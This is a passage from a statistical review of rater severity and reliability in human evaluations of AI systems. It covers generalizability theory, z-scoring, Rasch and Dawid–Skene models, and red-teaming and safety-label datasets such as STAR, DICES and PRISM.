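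The audit's decision study estimates the reliability of the current ranking at 0.336 and projects that 27 raters would raise it to 0.8, but the mean squares do not support this projection.

In generalizability theory, the estimated variance of the systems' true averages is

σ²_s = (11.85 − 20.25) / (290 × 3) = −0.0097.

Analysts would report this estimate of system variance as zero, which makes the reliability zero for any number of raters. The calculation leaves out the system-by-sentence interaction, but including it would lower the estimate further unless the interaction's estimated variance were negative.

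The figure of 0.336 appears to come from treating the variance of the eight *observed* averages as the true variance. The averages run from 3.325 to 3.667. Their squared deviations from the overall mean add up to 0.0954, and dividing by 8 gives 0.0119. The error variance of each average is 20.25/870 = 0.0233. The reliability would then be

0.0119 / (0.0119 + 0.0233) = 0.34.

A small system-by-sentence variance of about 0.09 would lower this to the reported 0.336. With the same numbers, 26 raters give a value just below 0.8 and 27 give one just above it, so the projection was very probably made this way.

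The mistake is to count error as a real difference between systems. The systems' observed averages vary partly because the systems differ and partly because three particular people rated them. If the systems were all equally good, the expected variance from the raters' disagreements alone would be 0.0233. The observed variance, calculated with the usual divisor of 7, is only 0.0136, so the averages are closer together than rater disagreement alone would predict. Treating the eight systems as fixed, as the audit does, doesn't avoid the problem, because their averages still contain the same error.

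An estimate of zero does not prove that the systems are equally good. With eight systems and three raters, a rough 95% interval for the reliability of the current ranking runs from 0 to 0.63. If the reliability is 0.63, about eight raters would be enough to reach 0.8, but if it is 0, no number of raters would be. A pilot with three raters is therefore too small to determine the size of the panel.

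The audit's more important conclusion survives the correction: collecting more sentences from the same three people would not produce a reliable ranking.

### One source of the disagreement

The raters disagreed partly because emojis affected their scores differently. Each additional emoji raised one rater's score by 0.33 points on average and another's by 0.09, while the third rater gave slightly lower scores to longer outputs. Across the eight systems, the average number of emojis accounted for 78.7% of the variance in average scores.

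To remove this influence, the audit compared systems only on sentences for which they had produced the same number of emojis. Across 2,599 such comparisons, Gemini-2.0-Flash moved from sixth place to first and Grok-4-Fast from last to fourth. The new ranking is not necessarily more accurate, because it still comes from the same three people and some pairs of systems rarely produced outputs of equal length. Gemma-3-27B averaged 4.95 emojis and Gemini-2.0-Flash 2.67, so when their outputs matched in length, at least one of them had produced an unusual number of emojis. A longer output may also deserve a higher score if its extra emojis express something the shorter one missed.

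### Standardizing each rater's scores

Researchers who evaluate machine translation often adjust for severity without a Rasch model. They convert each rater's scores to z-scores:

z = (score − rater's average) / rater's standard deviation.

Converting each rater's scores to z-scores gives every rater an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. *ELQA* (2022), a study of answers to questions about English, used z-scores because some raters might be more generous than others even if they ranked the systems identically. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) applied them to experts' translation scores.

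Subtracting each rater's average assumes that all raters received equally good items. Suppose system A's responses deserve an average of 6 and system B's an average of 4. Two raters score the same number of responses, but rater 1 receives more of A's, while rater 2, who is 1.2 points harsher, receives more of B's.

| Share of A's responses scored by rater 1 (and of B's by rater 2) | Difference in raw averages | Difference after subtracting each rater's average |
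|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 70% | 2.48 | 1.68 |
| 90% | 2.96 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 3.20 | 0 |

The raw averages exaggerate the true difference of 2 points because the harsher rater scored more of the weaker system's responses. Subtracting each rater's average removes the effect of severity, but also removes part of the real difference between the systems. A model that estimates system averages and rater severities together would recover the 2 points in every row except the last, where no rater scored both systems.

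Dividing by the standard deviation also assumes that all raters' scores should have the same spread. This helps when a rater keeps to the middle of the scale, but it magnifies that rater's random errors. Suppose real differences in quality give one rater's scores a standard deviation of 1 point and give a second rater, who keeps to the middle, a standard deviation of only 0.5, while both raters' random errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. After standardization, the random errors have a standard deviation of 0.45 for the first rater and 0.71 for the second. The scores of someone who rated at random would also have a standard deviation of 1 after standardization, and so the same nominal weight as a careful rater's.

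### What z-scores add in practice

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) tested z-scores on nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators. The raters marked errors in each translation, and a formula turned the errors into a score, where lower was better. Seven people rated 15 English–German systems and six rated 13 English–Chinese systems. Three raters scored every system's translation of each document.

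Riley and colleagues repeatedly sampled subsets of the ratings to simulate smaller studies. They then checked, for pairs of these simulated studies, whether every significant difference in one had the same direction in the other. They measured stability as the share of pairs that passed.

Z-scores gave more stable rankings than raw scores, but the gain was often modest when the same rater scored all the systems' translations of a document and the raters had equal workloads. This is expected, since a rater's severity then affects all the systems alike. The gain was larger when a few raters did most of the rating or when different raters scored different systems. Riley and colleagues therefore recommend z-scores only weakly, but strongly recommend giving all translations of a document to the same rater, which roughly doubled stability for English–German compared with no grouping.

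They also tried multiplying each rater's scores by a constant so that all raters had the same average. This keeps the score of an error-free translation at 0, whereas z-scoring gives it a different value for each rater. The results were less consistent than with z-scores. A third method gave more weight to raters who found more errors, on the theory that experts rarely mark false errors but often miss real ones. This helped little when different raters scored different systems.

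In the English–Chinese data, the six raters formed two groups of three with no documents in common. A plain MFRM with a separate quality term for each translation therefore cannot compare severities between the groups. Z-scores still put all six raters on one scale, by assuming that both sets of documents produced equally good translations on average. That assumption would be reasonable if documents were assigned at random. If one group had received harder documents, the z-scores would have hidden the difference in difficulty, though comparisons between systems within each document would still have been fair.

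A method could make rankings more stable while moving them further from the truth, as Riley and colleagues acknowledge. In the 90% row of the table, for example, subtracting averages would repeatedly give a difference near 0.72 instead of 2. The simulated studies by Riley and colleagues also drew on the same six or seven people, so they cannot show how a ranking would change with an entirely new panel.

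A newer translation protocol, *Contrastive ESA* (2026), has raters judge several translations at once. It tests stability by ranking the systems from random subsets of the data, and separately measures how closely raters reproduce their own scores and one another's. The second check is useful because a stable ranking could merely reflect the preferences of the particular people who took part.

### Scored preferences in PRISM

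Many preference datasets can't be used to measure severity because they record only which response a person chose. PRISM also records scores. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with language models and gave 68,371 ratings. To start each conversation, a person wrote a prompt and rated up to four responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a number from 1 to 100 that the person could not see.

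A rater's severity cancels out in comparisons between their ratings of several responses to the same prompt. Ratings from different people are much harder to compare, because each participant wrote their own prompts and rated the responses to them. If one person's ratings average 80 and another's average 55, the second person may be a harsher rater or may have asked harder questions.

In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) gave some of the same responses to outside raters. They selected 100 prompts with two responses each and collected about nine ratings per response from people who read them as text, while a separate group listened to them as audio. On average, the outside readers' scores were within half a point of the original participants'. This suggests that writing the prompt did not make people much harsher or more generous overall, but it does not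 show how much individuals differed.

For a subset of 30 prompts, Broukhim and colleagues report the variance components of the text ratings:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Response | 59.4 | 8.5% |
| Rater | 170.9 | 24.4% |
| Residual | 470.2 | 67.1% |

The rater component corresponds to a standard deviation of 13 points on the slider. Differences in rater severity accounted for almost three times as much variance as differences between the responses. A developer who pooled raw scores from different people could easily judge a response to be good because its rater was generous.

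Removing severity would leave most of the disagreement. It would raise the reliability of a single rating from 59.4/700.5 = 0.08 to 59.4/529.6 = 0.11, and that of the average of nine ratings from 0.45 to 0.53. This subset was unusually hard to rate consistently. Over all 100 prompts, the reliability of a single rating was 0.24, and it would rise to about 0.30 if severity made up the same share of the error. The responses were short, and Broukhim and colleagues had removed potentially offensive content, so these figures may not apply to long answers or safety labels.

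### The same people two years later

*PRISM-X* brought back 530 of the participants in 2025. Each had four conversations with the same four models, without knowing which was which, and rated every model from 0 to 100. The model fine-tuned on their individual preferences scored 5.78 points higher than the original model and 1.46 points higher than one fine-tuned on everyone's combined preferences.

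These differences are smaller than the 13-point spread in severity among Broukhim and colleagues' raters, but severity cancels out when comparing the models because every participant rated all four. The analysis also allowed participants to differ in their average rating, but not in their preferences between the models, which is the interaction that undermined the emoji benchmark.

The omission matters much less with 530 raters than with three. The published confidence interval for the 5.78-point difference implies a standard error of about 0.67. If individual preferences for each model had a standard deviation of 8 points, the correct standard error would be about 0.79. The 5.78-point difference would remain highly significant, but the 1.46-point difference would no longer be significant at the 5% level. The 8-point figure is only an illustration, but the ratings could provide a real estimate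 because each person rated each model four times.

People's ratings were also inconsistent with their own rankings, and constant severity cannot cause this inconsistency. *PRISM-X* asked participants to rank the four models as well as rate them, and the two orders had an average Kendall correlation of 0.57. If ties are ignored, the orders agreed on about 79% of pairs of models. The model with the highest rating was also the person's first choice in 68.8% of trials.

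The original PRISM data include repeated ratings of identical responses. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which the same person had scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. One participant scored a simple greeting from a model 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, and no single severity value could correct all three scores. They selected these cases because the scores differed, so the cases do not show how common such large changes are.

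## Reanalysed red-team and safety labels

In red-teaming, the person who rates an attack is often the person who wrote it, which raises a problem that ratings of summaries and translations do not.

### Attackers who rated their own success

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022), an early large red-teaming study from Anthropic, describes 38,961 conversations in which 324 crowdworkers tried to make a language model say something harmful. The attackers chose their own topics and rated their own success from 0 to 4 after each conversation. Most ratings were near the top or bottom of the scale, and attackers reported success about 35% of the time.

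Self-ratings mix a red-teamer's skill at attacking with their threshold for flagging, as in the earlier example of two red-teamers. Collecting more self-ratings does not separate skill from threshold.

Ganguli and colleagues checked their results with a mixed model that gave each attacker a separate intercept, which combines the attacker's skill and rating threshold. Comparing the language models doesn't require separating the two, because the researchers assigned attackers to models at random and did not tell them which model they had. Separating them is necessary for estimating an absolute success rate, finding the best attackers or deciding whether a particular conversation was harmful.

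The study had a second measure of harm that depended less on individual thresholds. At each turn, attackers saw two responses and picked the more harmful one. An attacker's severity cancels out in this choice because it applies equally to both responses. The researchers trained a preference model on these choices and used it to score every conversation. The scores agreed with the self-ratings on average but varied widely among attacks with the same self-rating.

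The two measures also differed on model size. According to the preference model, larger models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback were harder to attack, while the self-ratings showed no clear trend. Attackers may have judged their success relative to how difficult the model was to attack. But the researchers had trained those same models to earn high scores from the preference model, so it was not a neutral measure either.

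### What a reviewed subset can recover

Three reviewers independently re-rated each of 1,000 conversations, 500 from each of two models. Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance among several raters, was only 0.32 for the attacker and the three reviewers. Kappa treats the difference between a 3 and a 4 as equal to the difference between a 0 and a 4. When the researchers counted 3 and 4 as success and everything else as failure, kappa rose to 0.49. Leaving out the attacker's ratings raised it further, to 0.55. Attackers may therefore have judged their own work somewhat differently from the reviewers, but kappa does not show whether they were more generous.

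The individual ratings could show how an attacker's standards differ from the reviewers', because subtracting the reviewers' average from the attacker's own rating of the same conversation cancels out how harmful the conversation was. In this invented example, attacker A seems much more successful than attacker B.

| | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|
| Own average, all attacks | 2.6 | 1.4 |
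| Own average, reviewed attacks | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Reviewers' average, same attacks | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Correction | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| Corrected average, all attacks | 1.6 | 1.8 |

After the correction, B is slightly ahead. The correction removes both the attacker's general threshold and any tendency to favour their own work. Separating those two effects would require the attackers to rate other people's conversations as well.

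A random sample of conversations covers attackers unevenly, which makes it less suited to correcting individual attackers' ratings. In the Anthropic study, about 50 people wrote 80% of the attacks. If they also wrote 80% of the reviewed conversations, each had about 16 reviewed. With random errors of 1 point, the standard error of each person's correction would be √((1 + 1/3)/16) = 0.29 points, ignoring differences in severity among the reviewers. The other attackers would average fewer than one reviewed conversation each. Reviewing a fixed number from every attacker would give more even coverage.

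A random sample works well for estimating an overall success rate. With 500 reviewed conversations per model, the sampling error is at most 2.2 percentage points. The result still depends on the reviewers' standards and ability to recognise harm. Ganguli and colleagues note that judging some conversations required specialist knowledge, which they could not be sure the crowdworkers had.

### Matching and arbitration in STAR

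Later programmes have relied less on the attacker's opinion. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind red-teaming method with separate roles for attackers, annotators and arbitrators. In January 2024, 225 attackers produced 8,360 dialogues, each testing one rule of a content policy and labelled in three steps.

1. The attacker recorded whether the model had broken the rule.
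2. Two annotators rated the dialogue on a four-point scale, from "definitely not broken" to "definitely broken", and explained their ratings in writing.
3. If their ratings were two or more points apart, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. The dataset keeps all three.

Medical professionals annotated dialogues about medicine, and fact-checkers annotated those about public discourse. For hate speech and stereotypes, the annotators usually belonged to the demographic group the attacker had tried to get the model to target.

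Arbitration helps when one annotator has overlooked something or misread the rule. It is less effective against severity, because two annotators with the same unusual threshold will usually agree. If one annotator in five had a very high flagging threshold, random pairing would assign two such annotators to 4% of the dialogues, and few of these would reach an arbitrator. An arbitrator's rating is also not independent of the first two, so a many-facet Rasch model (MFRM) that treated it as a third independent rating would overstate the precision of the result.

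Agreement in STAR was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50 on the full scale and 0.47 after reducing the ratings to yes or no. Some annotators disagreed about the instructions, such as whether a fictional story containing stereotypes broke the rule. Clearer guidelines could settle such disagreements, whereas a severity correction would only adjust for their average effect on each annotator's ratings.

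Matching annotators to the targeted group makes comparisons between groups harder to interpret. Weidinger and colleagues report that the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. But the annotators who judged each set of dialogues mostly belonged to the group it targeted. If the two groups of annotators had different thresholds, that could explain part of the result.

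The study has some evidence for separating the two explanations. As an experiment, the researchers gave some dialogues to annotators from outside the targeted group, and 17% of the dialogues about demographic groups had annotators from both inside and outside the group. On hate speech, members of the targeted group judged the rule broken in 50% of cases, and outsiders did in 41%. On stereotypes, the difference was not significant (44% against 41%). The combined figure for outsiders is unclear, because the paper gives 30% in one place and 39% in another, and neither is consistent with 41% on both rules.

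STAR's data could also be used to separate attackers' thresholds from any favouritism towards their own work. At least 198 of the 313 participants both attacked and annotated, so their judgements of their own dialogues could be compared with their judgements of other people's.

Few of the red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed used any human annotation, so published studies that collect several human opinions on each attack are now the exception.

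### Five raters from DICES

The DICES dataset has no self-rating. It contains conversations between people and a chatbot, all rated by the same 123 people. *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments* (Niu, Bradley and colleagues, December 2025) fits an MFRM to a random sample of five raters and 100 conversations. Raters judged each conversation on six criteria: harmful content, bias, misinformation, political affiliation, violation of policy guidelines, and overall safety. They could answer no, unsure or yes, which Niu and colleagues scored as 0, 1 and 2.

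The raters' severities ranged from −0.83 to 1.66 logits. The rater at 1.66, whom Niu and colleagues call the "most severe", had the highest threshold for flagging harm and reported the least of it. Higher scores meant more harm, and nearly all of this rater's scores were close to zero.

The gap of 2.49 logits between the raters with the lowest and highest thresholds is very large. At each step up the scale, it multiplies the odds of the higher category by e^2.49, or about 12. Going from no to yes takes two steps, so under the model the odds of yes against no are about 145 times higher for the rater with the lowest threshold. The estimated harm levels of the 100 conversations ranged from −0.72 to 0.99 logits, a narrower range than that of the five raters.

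Pairs of raters gave identical answers only 28% to 63% of the time, but their infit values ranged from 0.89 to 1.16, so each rater was consistent while applying a very different threshold from the others.

The middle category, "unsure", limits the estimates. It was not the most likely answer at any level of harm, so raters in effect used a yes-no scale. Scoring it as 1 also assumes that uncertainty lies halfway between safe and harmful, but a rater who does not understand a conversation may be unsure about it without considering it moderately harmful.

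Giving each rater a single severity score may also be too simple, because the six criteria did not measure a single dimension. A one-factor model fitted poorly, and a separate test suggested three factors. Misinformation and political affiliation were only weakly related to the main factor, which was almost identical to the overall rating. Raters agreed fairly well about political affiliation (an intraclass correlation of 0.62) but hardly at all about policy violations (0.03). A rater's average severity across such different criteria may be a poor correction for any one of them.

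Niu and colleagues also cite the residuals, the differences between the ratings and the model's predictions, as evidence of several dimensions, but this evidence is weaker. The largest pattern in the residuals accounted for 27% of their variance, which for six criteria is an eigenvalue of about 1.6, below the limit of 2 that they recommend. The average correlation between residuals was −0.14, which they interpret as a sign that raters saw some harms as opposites. But if the residuals of six criteria add up to zero and have equal variances, their average correlation is −0.2.

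Niu and colleagues report a separation index of 11.87 for the five raters, which is the estimated spread of their true severities divided by the typical standard error. An index this high means only that the raters' severities were estimated precisely relative to their spread. It does not support the paper's conclusion that the raters fall into at least ten distinguishable levels of severity, because five people can occupy at most five levels. The precision is probably overstated too, since a person's six answers about one conversation are not independent.

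Five raters also provide little information about the other 118. If severities in the pool are normally distributed, a range of 2.49 logits among five people suggests a standard deviation of about 1.1 logits, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.6 to 2.9.

The analysis also could not test whether correcting for severity improves safety labels. All five raters scored all 100 conversations, so the correction cannot change the conversations' order. The correction would matter if only two or three of the 123 raters had scored each conversation, as in most labelling projects. Niu and colleagues regard the differences in severity as legitimate differences in how people perceive harm, so they do not argue for removing them.

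### A sparse design with 11,143 raters

Niu and colleagues used five raters to keep the computation feasible, but researchers in Berkeley had already fitted a similar model to ratings from thousands of people. Their Measuring Hate Speech corpus contains 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, labelled by 11,143 crowdworkers on ten criteria. It is one of the largest sets of safety labels designed for a Rasch analysis, although the comments are not AI outputs. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues describe the corpus in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (2020), as do Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (2022).

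The team built the scale as follows.

1. They defined levels of speech from support for a group to calls for genocide, and chose ten example comments for each. In the 2022 description there are seven levels, so this reference set has 70 comments.
2. They wrote ten criteria that apply to different parts of the scale. Many mildly hostile comments are disrespectful, for example, but only the most extreme call for violence.
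3. Because less than 1% of online comments are hateful, they used a preliminary model to find likely examples and included far more of them than a random sample would contain.
4. They gave each rater 26 comments, of which six came from the reference set and 20 were ordinary comments. Each ordinary comment was meant to have four raters.
5. They fitted the MFRM four times, removing more unreliable raters and merging answer categories that raters did not use consistently. The question about genocide, for instance, went from five possible answers to two.

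Each rater saw only about 0.05% of the comments. Two raters chosen at random would share about half a reference comment on average, far too little to compare them directly. The design works because each reference comment has many raters. Sachdeva and Boudol, who later had language models rate the same corpus, report more than 200 annotations for each, and Kennedy and colleagues give a range of 500 to 1,200. The reference comments' positions on the scale are therefore known almost exactly, and each rater can be compared with the whole pool through them.

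The ordinary comments provide more information about severity than the reference comments do. In the additive model, a comment of known quality counts as one observation of a rater's severity. A comment with three other raters counts as 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75 of an observation, if the others' severities are known. Each rater thus has the equivalent of 6 observations from the reference comments and 15 from the ordinary ones. With the residual variance of 0.70 used in earlier examples, the standard error of a rater's severity on one criterion would be √(0.70/21) = 0.18 points, about a third of the 0.55-point standard deviation of severities in those examples.

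The assignment plan also spread these links widely. Ordinary comments stayed in groups of four, and each group went to four raters, so a rater shared comments with up to 15 others. Kennedy and colleagues confirmed that all the raters and comments formed one connected network. No two points in it were more than six steps apart.

### How the team checked the hate-speech scale

The estimated difficulties of the criteria broadly followed the order the team had expected. Negative sentiment was the easiest to endorse, at −2.62 logits, followed by disrespect at −2.26. Dehumanization was at 0.61, violence at 2.22 and genocide at 3.11. All ten criteria had infit and outfit values between 0.85 and 1.19.

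In another check, the reference comments' average scores rose from each theoretical level to the next, but hostility was barely distinguishable from dehumanization, and so was violence from genocide. Some comments seemed to belong in a neighbouring level. Kennedy and colleagues concluded that they should revise the reference set and perhaps merge some levels. The severity estimates do not depend on these levels, because the model estimates every reference comment's position from the ratings.

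The separation reliability was 0.94 for both comments and raters. For raters, this means error accounted for only 6% of the variance in estimated severities, assuming a rater's ten answers about a comment are independent. They probably are not, since someone who finds a comment insulting will usually also find it disrespectful. If the ten answers carried only as much information as three independent ones, error would account for 20% of the variance and the reliability would be 0.80. The reliability for comments is high partly because the team deliberately included many extreme comments. It would be lower for ordinary social-media posts, which differ less.

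Agreement was much lower than these reliabilities. Sachdeva and colleagues report alphas below 0.5 on every criterion before they merged answer categories. Kennedy and colleagues argue that correcting for rater bias "supersedes" agreement as a measure of quality. That is reasonable when severity causes the disagreement, because the model can remove it. But alpha also falls when raters answer carelessly or understand a comment differently, and a severity term does not correct for either problem.

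To exclude careless raters, the team removed people whose infit was below 0.37 or above 1.9, who finished too quickly, who had suspicious network addresses, or who failed to notice which groups the comments targeted. It also removed people with extreme severities. These filters left 8,472 raters (about three-quarters) and 39,565 comments (about four-fifths).

Excluding consistent raters for extreme severity is hard to justify, because the model is meant to correct for severity. Some of these raters may have given nearly the same answer to everything, in which case the model could not estimate their severities well. Others may have had unusual opinions about hate speech. An analyst could compare the comment scores with and without this second group before deciding whether to drop them.

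Some questionnaire answers were also missing because of how the rater read the comment. Anyone who thought a comment mentioned no identity group skipped the remaining scale questions, so a rater who did not recognise a coded slur left most of the criteria blank instead of scoring them low. The team reduced this problem by highlighting known slurs and explaining which group each might refer to.

### Severity or separate error rates?

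On many safety forms, raters mark only whether an item is harmful. Dawid and Skene's 1979 model is an alternative to the Rasch model for these yes–no labels. In their model, each item is either harmful or harmless, and rater r has probability a_r of flagging a harmful item and probability b_r of flagging a harmless one.

The Rasch model has only one parameter per rater, so a higher threshold lowers both probabilities. The table assumes that harmful items have a harm of 1.5 logits and harmless ones −1.5.

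| Rater | Flags harmful items (a) | Flags harmless items (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold −1 | 92% | 38% |
| Threshold 0 | 82% | 18% |
| Threshold +1 | 62% | 8% |
| Careless | 60% | 40% |

The log-odds of a and b differ by 3 for each of the first three raters, but by only 0.8 for the careless rater. No change of threshold could produce that smaller difference. A Dawid–Skene model can represent all four raters.

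The odds that an item is harmful, given its labels, are the prior odds multiplied by a_r/b_r for every rater who flags it and by (1 − a_r)/(1 − b_r) for every rater who does not. If 20% of items are harmful and two of three raters flag an item, the chance that it is harmful is 15% when all three raters have a threshold of −1, 53% when their thresholds are 0, and 87% when they are +1. Majority voting would label the item harmful in all three cases.

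It matters which two of the three raters flagged an item when the raters differ in accuracy, but not when they differ only in severity, just as only the total matters in a Rasch model. For example, a panel might consist of the careless rater and two better raters with a threshold of 0. An item flagged by the two better raters has a 77% chance of being harmful, compared with 27% if it is flagged by one of them and the careless rater.

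Raters' error rates can be estimated without knowing in advance which items are harmful. The usual procedure first treats the majority vote as correct and estimates each rater's error rates from it. It then uses those rates to recalculate each item's chance of being harmful, and repeats the two estimates until the values settle. Enough raters must label the same items for this to work. If the same two people label everything, their four possible combinations of answers provide three independent proportions, too few to estimate five unknowns (two error rates per person and the share of harmful items). Three people provide seven independent proportions for seven unknowns.

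A Dawid–Skene model, unlike a Rasch model, can sometimes detect that the whole pool of raters is too lenient. Suppose 20% of items are harmful, and every rater flags half of these and 2% of the rest. The raw flag rate is then 11.6%. With enough raters per item, the items fall into two groups, one that about half the raters flag and one that almost nobody flags, and the model can use this split to recover the true 20%.

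That ability depends on harm coming in two distinct classes, which is doubtful for many safety labels. Suppose half of the harmful items are blatant and each rater flags 95% of them, while half are subtle and each rater flags 35%, for an average of 65%. If three raters missed items independently at that average rate, all three would miss 4% of the harmful items, but here all three would miss 14%. A two-class model assumes that raters miss harmful items independently, but their misses are correlated because the same subtle items are hard for all of them. The Rasch model handles degrees of harm better, but has no parameter for a careless rater.

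Separate error rates also need more labels per rater than a severity estimate does. If a rater labels 26 items and 20% are harmful, only about five provide information about the rater's detection rate, whereas a severity estimate uses all 26. If the true detection rate is 80%, its standard error is about 18 percentage points, even when an expert has already identified the harmful items. A severity term with partial pooling is therefore a safer starting point when each rater has labelled few items, and separate error rates are more useful for regular raters or for detecting spam.

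### STABLEVAL and hard labels

*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of error rates to evaluate AI systems. Its model allows several levels of quality and adds prior distributions that prevent extreme estimates. It differs from the version of Dawid–Skene tested in the paper mainly in its last step. That version turns each item's probabilities into one label, while STABLEVAL gives the item its expected score. For yes–no harm labels, the expected score is the probability that the item is harmful.

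An attack success rate can differ greatly depending on whether it is calculated by labelling each attack with its more likely outcome or by averaging the probabilities of success. If each of 100 attacks has a 30% chance of having succeeded, the first method gives a success rate of 0% and the second gives 30%.

In simulations, Dawid–Skene labels had the lowest average error, STABLEVAL came second and majority voting was worst. The choice of method mattered less for ranking systems. All the methods ranked them with more than 98.8% accuracy, even when 40% of the simulated raters were adversarial. In real preference labels from MT-Bench, a set of questions for chatbots, only 16.6% of responses had unanimous labels. On this data, STABLEVAL's rankings changed least when the researchers removed some raters.

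Bonagiri and colleagues took their safety data from ConvAbuse, in which eight people had rated conversations with two chatbots for abuse. All three methods ranked the chatbots identically, however many raters the researchers removed. This was an easy test, because there were only two systems and 78.4% of the responses had unanimous labels. The identical rankings also don't show that the methods would give the same absolute rate of abuse. The researchers had already set a threshold for abuse by merging "ambiguous" with "not abusive" before the analysis.

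The paper also proves that STABLEVAL's scores from a subset of the raters approach those from the full pool as the number of items grows. The proof assumes that the model is correct, including that each rater makes the same kinds of errors on every system. A rater who is harsher on one system than on the others violates that assumption. The paper acknowledges that biases shared between raters would also violate the model, and that estimates may be unstable when labels are sparse.

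## Who the raters are, and whether severity should be removed

Studies that record raters' age, gender and ethnicity can show whether flagging thresholds differ between groups, and whether some people notice harms that others miss.

### Ethnicity, gender and the safety of conversations

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed ratings of 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. There were 252 raters from the United States and India, and 60 to 104 of them rated each conversation. (DICES, from which Niu and colleagues took their five raters, contains the same conversations.)

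Raters answered 16 to 24 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply. The researchers counted a rater's verdict as unsafe if any answer was "unsafe". This rule magnifies small differences between raters' thresholds. If the answers to 16 questions were independent, raising the chance of an "unsafe" answer to each question from 2% to 4% would raise the chance of an unsafe verdict from 28% to 48%.

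The model adds up four terms:

z = rater effect + conversation effect + demographic effects + random error.

The verdict is safe if z falls below a lower cutoff, unsafe if it exceeds an upper one, and unsure in between. This model is close to a many-facet Rasch model with partial pooling, except that the errors follow a normal distribution instead of a logistic one. Some versions treat demographic effects as independent, while others let ethnicity interact with gender, age, education and either the phase of data collection or an expert's rating of how harmful the conversation was.

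Homan and colleagues conclude that ethnicity mattered only in combination with other factors, but their simpler model shows clear average differences between ethnic groups. They publish exponentiated coefficients as odds ratios, but in a model with normal errors these are not odds ratios. The table converts the coefficients to the probability that a rater would call a conversation unsafe, if an otherwise similar White rater would do so 10% of the time.

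| Rater's ethnicity | Chance of an unsafe verdict | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| South Asian | 44% | 31–58% |
| Indigenous | 32% | 14–56% |
| Latine | 15% | 8–25% |
| Black | 13% | 6–23% |
| East Asian | 3% | 1–6% |

The effects of ethnicity seem to disappear in the model with interactions because each ethnicity coefficient then applies only to the reference group, men with a college degree in the first phase. The South Asian figure may also partly reflect raters' country of residence, which the models do not account for.

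The interactions with gender are still informative. If men of each ethnicity called a conversation unsafe 10% of the time, the model implies that White women would do so 15% of the time, South Asian women 28% and East Asian women 4%. The interval for the South Asian interaction includes zero, so the evidence is firmer for East Asian women, although the dataset had only 24 East Asian raters.

Indigenous raters responded most strongly to the severity of harm. Their chance of rating a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, while that of White raters rose by only 11 percentage points. Part of this gap reflects their different starting points. According to the published coefficients, going from benign to extreme raises z by about 0.57 for White raters and 0.89 for Indigenous raters. If White raters had also started at 20%, an increase of 0.57 would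 have raised their chance by 19 points. The remaining difference is uncertain because only ten raters identified as Indigenous.

Demographics leave most of the variation between raters unexplained. In the model with interactions, rater effects still have a standard deviation of about 0.81 among people with the same demographic profile. If a typical member of a group calls a conversation unsafe 10% of the time, a member one standard deviation more inclined to flag does so 32% of the time. Letting each rater respond differently to severity improved the model's predictions more than adding the ethnic interactions did.

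### Thirty groups rating images

For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited similar numbers of people from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. The 637 raters who remained after attention checks had each scored about 50 of 1,000 AI-generated images. They rated from 0 to 4 how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the study, gives the averages.

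| Raters | Harmful to you | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |

The gap between Black and White raters falls from 0.43 to 0.20 points when the question is about other people, and the gap between women and men falls from 0.23 to 0.09. A rater's apparent severity therefore depends partly on whose harm the question is about.

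Rastogi and colleagues looked for images that only one group would flag by repeatedly drawing five ratings from the group and five from everyone else. They kept an image if, in at least half of the draws, its average rating crossed the threshold in one sample but not the other. South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 of the 450 images for bias that the remaining raters passed. For each type of harm, women flagged 9 to 14 images that men passed, and they also flagged most of the images that men flagged. This suggests that women have a lower threshold for flagging. If each group had flagged many images that the other passed, the groups would be noticing different harms.

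Group membership only weakly predicts individual opinions here too. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Black raters agreed with one another at 0.26 and with other raters at 0.23. Agreement may be higher for ordinary images, because the researchers favoured images on which trained safety raters had disagreed.

### Responsiveness to severity

A group with low harm scores may have a high flagging threshold, or it may not distinguish well between mild and serious harm. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, propose two measures of whether scores rise as content gets worse. Both need a reference label of safe or unsafe for each item, which can come from trained raters who apply a written policy or from the rest of the crowd.

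Weighted recall area (WRA) is the chance that a random unsafe item gets a higher score than a random safe one. Ties count as failures.

Monotonic precision area (MPA) tests whether each step up the scale signals more danger. Let p_s be the share of items with score s that the reference labels unsafe. For each score s, the measure adds up

p_s − (the highest of p_0, …, p_i)

over every lower score i. It then adds the results for all scores and divides by the largest possible total.

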